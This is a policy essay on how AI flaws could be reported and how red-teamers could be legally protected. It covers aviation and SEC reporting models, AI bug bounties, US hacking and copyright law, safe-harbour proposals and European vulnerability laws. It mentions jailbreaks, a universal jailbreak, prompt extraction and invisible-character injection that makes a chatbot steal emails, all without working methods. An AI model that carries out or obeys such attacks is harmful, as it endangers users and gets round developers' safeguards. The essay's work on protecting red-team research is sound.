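Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They write their names and contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read the report, check it for urgent dangers, and may phone the person with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Analysts remove the names of people and companies, make dates and times less specific, and add selected reports to a public database.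 If a danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix the problem.

Pilots have two kinds of legal protection. FAA rules forbid the agency to use a NASA report as evidence against the person who filed it. The agency may still learn of the violation in another way, for example from a radar recording. In that case it can put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

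- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot responsible for another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

Accidents and crimes lose the protection of secrecy as well. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

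NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, or about 400 per working day, compared with the 330 or so a day that reached NHTSA's single reader in 2014. NASA has received over two million reports since 1976 and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The system's effect on safety is harder to measure. Alerts have led airports and the FAA to correct confusing charts, markings and procedures. In 1981, NASA researchers found that more than 70% of about 28,000 reports involved problems in passing information between people, which helped draw attention to how crews communicate. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, simulators and collision warnings have also improved, and nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports. NASA warns against using the reports to calculate how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

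### Whether the aviation model fits AI

Pilots mostly report their own mistakes and fear punishment by the regulator, whereas AI researchers report a company's mistakes and mainly fear retaliation by the company. A regulator's promise not to punish people who report therefore helps AI researchers much less than it helps pilots. NASA's reporting system for pilots includes no comparable promise that airlines will not retaliate.

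The promise also partly explains why aviation gets so many reports. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has a selfish reason to file within 10 days. A user who has seen a chatbot give a wrong dose gains nothing by reporting it, so a reporting system for AI with the same design would probably attract fewer reports per thousand potential reporters.

Removing the company's name from reports works in aviation because a confusing chart can mislead any airline's crew. An AI report without the model's name would be almost useless. An AI reporting system should protect the reporter and still identify the product, so the developer will always have some clues about who made the report.

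The aviation system also gives up some enforcement. NASA can warn the FAA about a runway hazard but can't supply a witness against a careless airline. An AI oversight body may need a researcher's original evidence to fine a developer, and deleting her name from the report would make that evidence much harder to use.

The aviation model fits better when people reporting AI problems have done something wrong themselves. A tester may have broken the terms of use or, in some countries, a computer-crime or copyright law. A company may have connected an agent to its customers' accounts without proper checks. A student may have received a dangerous answer from a chatbot after asking for help with something illegal. These people have the same reason as pilots to avoid reporting to a body that can punish them, and their reports may be some of the most informative.

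An oversight body could serve both groups by having a small independent office receive reports, hold the names and pass on the rest under a case number. Investigators would send questions through that office and learn a reporter's name only if the reporter agreed to be a witness. Immunity could cover inadvertent breaches and good-faith tests, with exceptions like NASA's for serious crimes and injuries.

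A separate receiving office adds another handover at which a report could get lost. For urgent reports, the office should have to pass on the facts within hours, and staff should regularly test this with invented cases. A body that only collects information, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, has less need for a separate office because it does not punish anyone itself. But it can forward reports to the attorney general, so it should tell people when it will include their names.

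### Paying for reports

Rewards can compensate people for some of the risk of reporting. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. People do not have to work for the company they report, and their information can come from their own analysis of public data, so an outsider with evidence like Harry Markopolos's could now qualify. People who report through a lawyer can stay anonymous until the SEC pays them.

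Tips to the SEC's whistleblower programme rose from 3,001 in fiscal 2012 to 24,980 in fiscal 2024. But two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, and everyone else sent fewer than 11,000. The SEC can now permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards.

The number of reports is a poor guide to their quality. "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of large American frauds, offers some better evidence. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The study found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and these findings concern employees, who can see things that outsiders can't.

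The SEC's formula would seldom work for AI. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never exceed the SEC's threshold. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it offers people who report violations no share of the fines.

A reward also encourages people to send guesses. If an AI tool can write a report for $1, a $5,000 reward makes it profitable to send any report with more than a one-in-5,000 chance of success. This problem led curl to stop paying rewards. An oversight body with a small budget could instead pay researchers for their time once it has confirmed a flaw, and consider only claims that come with a demonstration that runs automatically.

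Developers already pay outsiders who find flaws, through programs called bug bounties, and clear targets help these programs work. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to defeat a new safeguard against questions about chemical weapons, with eight levels to pass. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations in about a week. Four people passed every level and shared $55,000, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any forbidden question. Participants could see whether they had passed a level, so staff did not have to read thousands of speculative claims. This design suits known dangers, but it would not have attracted a report that a companion app had stopped offering a helpline.

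### Bounties that require silence

Some bounties require participants to keep their findings secret. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and messages with the company.

OpenAI had a good reason to stop people from publishing a working method. But a broad agreement could make a researcher afraid to tell an oversight body about a flaw the company did nothing about. Researchers must sign to take part, and they may not know whether a court would enforce the agreement against them for reporting to the government.

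In financial law, an SEC rule forbids anyone from obstructing a person who wants to report a possible violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million for asking clients to sign settlements that stopped them from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. The rule protected these clients even though they were outsiders, whom an employment law would not have covered.

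No agreement should be able to delay a researcher's confidential report to an oversight body, or make the researcher repay a bounty for sending one. An AI law could apply this rule to bounties, research grants, access agreements and terms of use. A developer could still ask a researcher not to publish a jailbreak until it had a fix, and never to publish instructions for a weapon.

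## Legal protection for people who test AI models

Someone who tests a model without the developer's permission may break a contract, and some tests may be crimes. A law that lets researchers report a flaw despite a confidentiality agreement does not protect them from liability for the testing that found it.

| Rule | What can trigger it | Who can act | How clear it is for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
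| Terms of service | Jailbreaking, or asking for forbidden content | The developer | Clear: most terms forbid it |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering a computer, or part of one, without permission | Federal prosecutors; companies with large enough losses | Fairly clear for ordinary prompts, unclear after a ban |
| Section 1201 of US copyright law | Getting around a technical lock on a copyrighted work | Injured companies; prosecutors, if the tester did it for profit | Probably doesn't cover jailbreak prompts |
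| Possession offences | Having the output, often whatever the purpose | Prosecutors | Clear for realistic images of child abuse, less so for other material |

### Terms of service

A red-teamer usually has to try to get past a model's safeguards, which most developers' terms forbid. The developer can then close the account or sue for breach of contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies of seven companies and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

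Their evidence came from their own experience and from talking to colleagues, so it leaves out people who were too afraid to start. Some of those who did start chose milder attacks than the ones they thought most important. Many tested Meta's Llama models, partly because they could download a copy and test it without risking having an account closed for misuse.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

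The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, prohibits people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that breaking the terms of service alone might violate the CFAA, because courts disagreed about the law's meaning.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), the court held that the act does not apply to people who have permission to access data but do so for an improper purpose. A subscriber who types a jailbreak into a chatbot therefore probably does not violate the act. The legal risk is greater if the prompt makes the chatbot open another customer's files, because the tester never had permission to see those.

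A ban also increases a researcher's legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A court might take the same view of a banned researcher who opens a second account. If she gives a false name, she may also risk liability for fraud. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected this risk because they believe the legal claims they still face are mostly civil.

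In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make products or their users safer. Breaking a restriction in the terms of service is also not enough for a charge on its own. But the policy gives no "free pass" to people acting in bad faith, such as someone who finds a flaw to extort money.

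The report about invisible characters fits this definition well. The one about the chatbot that gives the wrong dose may not, because the chatbot can fail without anyone breaching its security. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, asked the department to cover AI testing explicitly (*Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, 2024). Later that year the department expressed support for protecting AI research, according to HackerOne (2024). But in January 2026 Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, still warned that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

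Even a tester who fits the definition has limited protection. State prosecutors can use their own computer-crime laws, and the Justice Department can withdraw its charging policy. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy has no effect on civil claims. A company can usually sue under the CFAA if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating a test may count towards that amount.

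### Section 1201 and the Copyright Office

Section 1201 prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it rejected one for research into whether AI models are trustworthy, mainly because it thought the researchers didn't need it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered several methods:

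- *Opening a new account after a ban.* The new password is valid, so the tester has not bypassed the login system, even if the terms forbid the account.
- *Avoiding limits on the number of requests.* These limits make users slow down but do not lock them out of a work. A program that waits between requests is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.
- *Jailbreak prompts.* The system seems to process them like any other prompt, and so many ordinary prompts pass the filters that the filters do not effectively control access.
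- *Hacking the login system.* This could break the law, but the researchers had not proposed it.

A banned researcher who opens a second account is therefore probably safe under section 1201 but may be at risk under the CFAA. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office, agreed with the Office about accounts and request limits. It disagreed about jailbreaks that trick a model into revealing its hidden instructions, which it said do bypass a technical measure. A court could side with either agency.

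The Copyright Office also found no specific example of AI research that section 1201 had stopped. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, though research that people were deterred from starting would leave few records. The office worried that an exemption would imply that other, similar research was illegal. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said the decision was not a judgement on the merits of the research.

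The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers can cite the office's decision if a company threatens them. However, they may still be liable if they break encryption for a purpose other than security, such as testing a model for discrimination.

The next review has begun, and petitions for new exemptions were due by 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The first comments are due on 7 December and the last on 22 March 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a group that missed the August deadline may have to wait another three years.

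### Crimes of possession

Some material is illegal to possess, no matter how a tester obtained it. US federal law bans sexual images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child, including computer-generated ones, and has no general exception for research. A tester who checks whether an image model will refuse to make such an image could commit a crime if the model produces one.

The law on images that depict no real child is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the government could not punish a man merely for privately possessing obscene AI-generated images of this kind, and prosecutors appealed. Researchers should not rely on that ruling. It is safer to test separately whether the model produces sexual images of adults and realistic, non-sexual images of children. A model that does both may well be able to combine them, and the tester can report that risk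 without creating an illegal image.

In Britain it is a crime to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses. A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb could rely on this defence, though an amateur might struggle to show that the work was academic.

### The safe-harbour proposals

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. The developer would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and waive conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in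 good faith.

Under a *technical* safe harbour, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it had closed by mistake. It would also offer independent review of access applications and a transparent appeals process. These protections matter because a researcher who cannot be sued can still lose the account she needs.

In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers
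- report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period or for as long as publishing them would be illegal
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming users
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it immediately and delete their copies

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in June 2024 that Congress enact a safe harbour for generative-AI research. In March 2025, 34 authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which combined legal protection with a system for delivering reports. The paper offers legal wording that developers can copy, a checklist for researchers, a standard report form and a design for bounties. It also proposes a centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

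The 2025 proposal puts the burden of proof on the company, which would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules. The protection would cover research into safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws, so testing the chatbot that gave wrong doses would qualify. The proposal also urges governments, when buying AI systems, to favour those that outsiders have evaluated. The prospect of a large government contract might persuade a developer to allow outside evaluation even if it had ignored researchers' requests.

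### What developers promise now

The main developers' ordinary terms still restrict testing. Google's 2024 terms forbid jailbreaking except as part of its own safety and bug-testing programmes. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy forbids jailbreaking a model to get harmful output unless the company has authorised it in advance. Since 2024, OpenAI's terms have forbidden users from bypassing its safety measures.

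Separate disclosure policies relax these bans for some researchers. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. At that time, Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That condition gives researchers little protection in a dispute, because the company can withdraw its promise by deciding that they acted in bad faith.

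Anthropic's more recent disclosure policy, which CyberScoop described in January 2026, protects people who test information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability and do no more than is needed to prove it. They must not tell a third party or the public about the flaw without "notice" from the company. Anthropic supports publication in principle and asks only to coordinate the timing. But if an oversight body counts as a third party, the policy could delay an urgent report. OpenAI has a network of outside red-teamers, but it selects the members and commissions their work.

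Other technology companies have narrower promises. For example, the safe harbour of IBM (2025) covers only security flaws.

HackerOne launched standard terms for AI research on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Under its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the terms agrees to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, and not to sue researchers or report them to the authorities. The terms cover flaws, vulnerabilities and "unintended" outcomes, so they apply well beyond security. They may not protect people who take sensitive data, copy a model to build a competing product, or withhold findings until they are paid.

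HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and cannot remove protection afterwards. If the company and researcher disagree, they should look to best practice. This standard is sensible, but the terms do not name anyone to apply it. HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research applies by default, but companies must opt in to the one for AI. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but has not necessarily adopted the AI terms.

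The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to the 2024 proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for their tests or published findings. The evaluators must:

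- not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and collect as little as possible if they come across any
- not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety
- not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others
- follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days

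"Technical means" should include closing an account, which a promise not to sue would not cover. But the code's promise protects only the evaluators a company chooses for this access, so it would not protect the academic who tested a model's biological safeguards with an ordinary subscription. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

### Why a company's promise is not enough

A developer can promise not to sue people who test its models, but that promise does not stop others from suing or bringing criminal charges. Prosecutors can charge a tester with possessing illegal images even if the developer invited the test, because the crime does not depend on the developer's consent.

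The promise does help with crimes that depend on a lack of permission. If a company has publicly authorised a kind of testing, a prosecutor will find it hard to prove that the tester accessed its computers without authorisation. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that company safe harbours protect researchers from civil but not criminal liability. They are right that only governments can reliably protect researchers from prosecution. They recommend that governments do this by statute or, less securely, through a policy like the Justice Department's.

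Researchers face a growing legal risk from companies other than the developer, because AI products increasingly work together. Suppose a researcher tests whether invisible characters on a web page can make a chatbot steal emails. One company may have made the model, another the chatbot and a third the email service. The model developer's permission covers only the model, and HackerOne's terms state that such permission does not bind third parties. The researcher can avoid much of the risk by using a web page she built herself and a mailbox that contains only invented messages.

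GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a partial solution. It may share the substance of a report with another affected company, but only after that company promises not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's name only with her written permission. An oversight body could ask for the same promise before forwarding a report, but a refusal should not delay an urgent warning.

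### Laws that protect people who report to an authority

Several European countries protect people who look for software vulnerabilities without permission, provided that they tell a public authority. Belgium has done so since February 2023, and its cybersecurity law of April 2024 contains the current conditions. Testers commit no offence by doing what is necessary to report a vulnerability if they:

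- act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm
- send a short notice to the organisation responsible for the system and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of discovering a possible vulnerability, naming the system and briefly describing the problem
- send both of them a full report within 72 hours of the discovery
- do no more than is necessary and proportionate to confirm the vulnerability and report it
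- do not publish information about it without the Centre's agreement
- get written agreement in advance before testing certain sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services and the courts

Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The tester must intend only to find vulnerabilities and improve security, must not have created the vulnerability, and must not seek any financial benefit beyond normal professional pay. The law rules out certain methods, including phishing, stealing passwords, installing malicious software and overloading a service. The tester must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days after the vulnerability is fixed.

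France offers less protection. Its officials normally have to report crimes they discover to prosecutors, but the national cybersecurity agency is exempt when someone reports a vulnerability in good faith to the agency alone. The agency also keeps the person's name confidential. The person could still be prosecuted if the affected company complained.

| | Belgium | Portugal | France |
|---|---|---|---|
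| What the tester gains | No offence for necessary acts | No punishment for qualifying acts | The agency need not alert prosecutors |
| Whom to tell | The organisation and the national centre | The system's owner, the national centre and anyone responsible for personal data involved | The national agency only |
| Deadline | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Immediately | None fixed |

These laws give testers a reason to report, as the promise of lighter penalties does for American pilots. They also protect people from prosecution even when the company never agreed to the test. But they concern vulnerabilities in computer systems, so they probably wouldn't help a researcher with evidence that a model gives wrong doses. They also don't stop a developer from closing a tester's account.

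Some of the conditions in Belgium and Portugal would be hard to apply to AI testing. A software tester often knows the moment she gets in, but someone measuring how often a chatbot fails may need 149 attempts before she has anything worth reporting. It is unclear which attempt would start Belgium's 24-hour reporting deadline. Portugal bans social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access. Many jailbreaks use the same tricks on a machine, and a court would have to decide whether the ban covers them. Portugal's rule on payment could also exclude people who test in the hope of a bounty.

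Britain has been slower to protect testers. Its Computer Misuse Act of 1990 made unauthorised access a crime and included no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. A defence limited to vulnerabilities would have the same gap as the Belgian law.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child-abuse images. Approval in advance suits this material better than a defence that a tester has to prove after an arrest. The amendment would not help independent academics unless they worked with an authorised organisation.

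### A model clause

The clause below illustrates how a law could protect AI testing. It borrows Belgium's duty to report but covers every kind of flaw.

1. **Who qualifies.** Anyone who tests an AI system mainly to find, confirm or report a flaw, whatever their job or nationality.
2. **Allowed methods.** Testers may use jailbreaks and automated prompts, and may open a new account if the developer closed the old one because of the test. They may not steal passwords, deceive people, enter other users' accounts, disrupt a service or copy a model to compete with it. Only organisations with a government licence may run tests likely to produce sexual images of children.
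3. **Limits on harm and data.** Testers must produce no more dangerous material than they need and must not use it. If they find personal data, they must stop that test, keep only what is needed to prove the flaw, and delete it when the oversight body tells them to.
4. **Duty to report.** Testers must report to the oversight body within seven days of concluding that a flaw exists, or within 24 hours if someone's life is at risk. They may warn the public at any time, but may not publish a working method of causing harm before a date that the body sets.
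5. **Protection.** Testers who meet these conditions commit no computer-misuse or copyright offence and owe the developer nothing for breaking its terms. Publishing too early removes protection for the publication, but not for the test.
6. **Disputes.** A developer may suspend an account immediately but must give its reasons. An independent adjudicator decides within ten working days whether to restore it. In court, the tester must produce some evidence of meeting the conditions, and the other side must then disprove it.

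The academic who tested a model's biological safeguards would qualify for protection under the clause because she used one subscription, recorded how often the model helped, encrypted the few answers she kept and reported four days after finishing her analysis. If an automated filter suspended her account halfway through, she could get it back within two weeks. Under the Belgian law, she would first have to argue that a weak safeguard is a vulnerability, and she would have no way to recover the account.

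Suppose a man finds a prompt that makes a chatbot write working malicious software, and he posts the prompt online. The post breaks the fourth condition, so the developer can sue him over it, and prosecutors can charge him if posting it was a crime. He is still protected for the test if he reports within seven days. Removing all his protection would deter posting more strongly, but it would also give him no reason to send the oversight body his notes after he had posted. He would have kept all his protection if he had posted only a warning that the chatbot could write malicious software.

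The third person sells access to a jailbroken chatbot that writes fraudulent emails, and calls himself a researcher when the police arrest him. He fails several conditions for protection because he sent no report and his customers used the output on real victims. Another criminal might promptly report one minor flaw as cover, but the protection would apply only to testing connected with that flaw. His sales records and the dates in his chat history would show what else he had been doing.

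### Developers' objections

Developers worry that criminals will use a safe harbour as cover. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a review of what someone did, so illegal conduct would remain illegal. This reply works better for legal protection than for protection against account suspension. A court can take months to examine someone's motives, but an automated filter has to block or allow an account within seconds, and a researcher's prompts may look just like a criminal's.

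The model clause deals with this by letting the developer suspend accounts before any dispute is resolved, so somebody has to hear appeals. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts a month for jailbreaking and 100 of them belong to honest testers. If all 100 appeal, along with 5% of the others, the adjudicator receives 595 cases, about one in six of them from an honest tester. At an hour each, these cases would occupy four to five full-time employees. Testers could reduce this work by filing a short, dated plan with the oversight body before they start. Filing should be optional, because an ordinary user who finds a flaw by accident has no plan.

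Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest another way to reduce mistaken suspensions. Universities and nonprofits would approve researchers, give them access through the institution's account, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. But if the developer chooses the institutions, it can leave out its critics. Someone like Reid Southen, an artist without a university post, also might not find an institution willing to vouch for him.

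A second worry is that developers would lose control over testing. A developer that approves every test can schedule them, protect its trade secrets and prevent several teams from overloading the same service. These aims are reasonable, which is why the clause forbids disruption and copying. However, a developer with a veto can also block research that would embarrass it. The law can let developers set technical limits, such as a maximum number of requests per minute, if the adjudicator can overrule limits that make a proper test impossible.

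Privacy is the hardest objection to answer fully. Models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data, and an agent may have access to other people's files. The people concerned have not agreed to a test and may never learn of it. Requiring researchers to delete such data immediately would protect these people best, but it could destroy the only proof that the model leaks. The clause therefore lets a tester keep a minimum of the data until the oversight body has seen it. A researcher showing that a model reveals phone numbers could keep two or three, with most of the digits hidden, and record how many others appeared.
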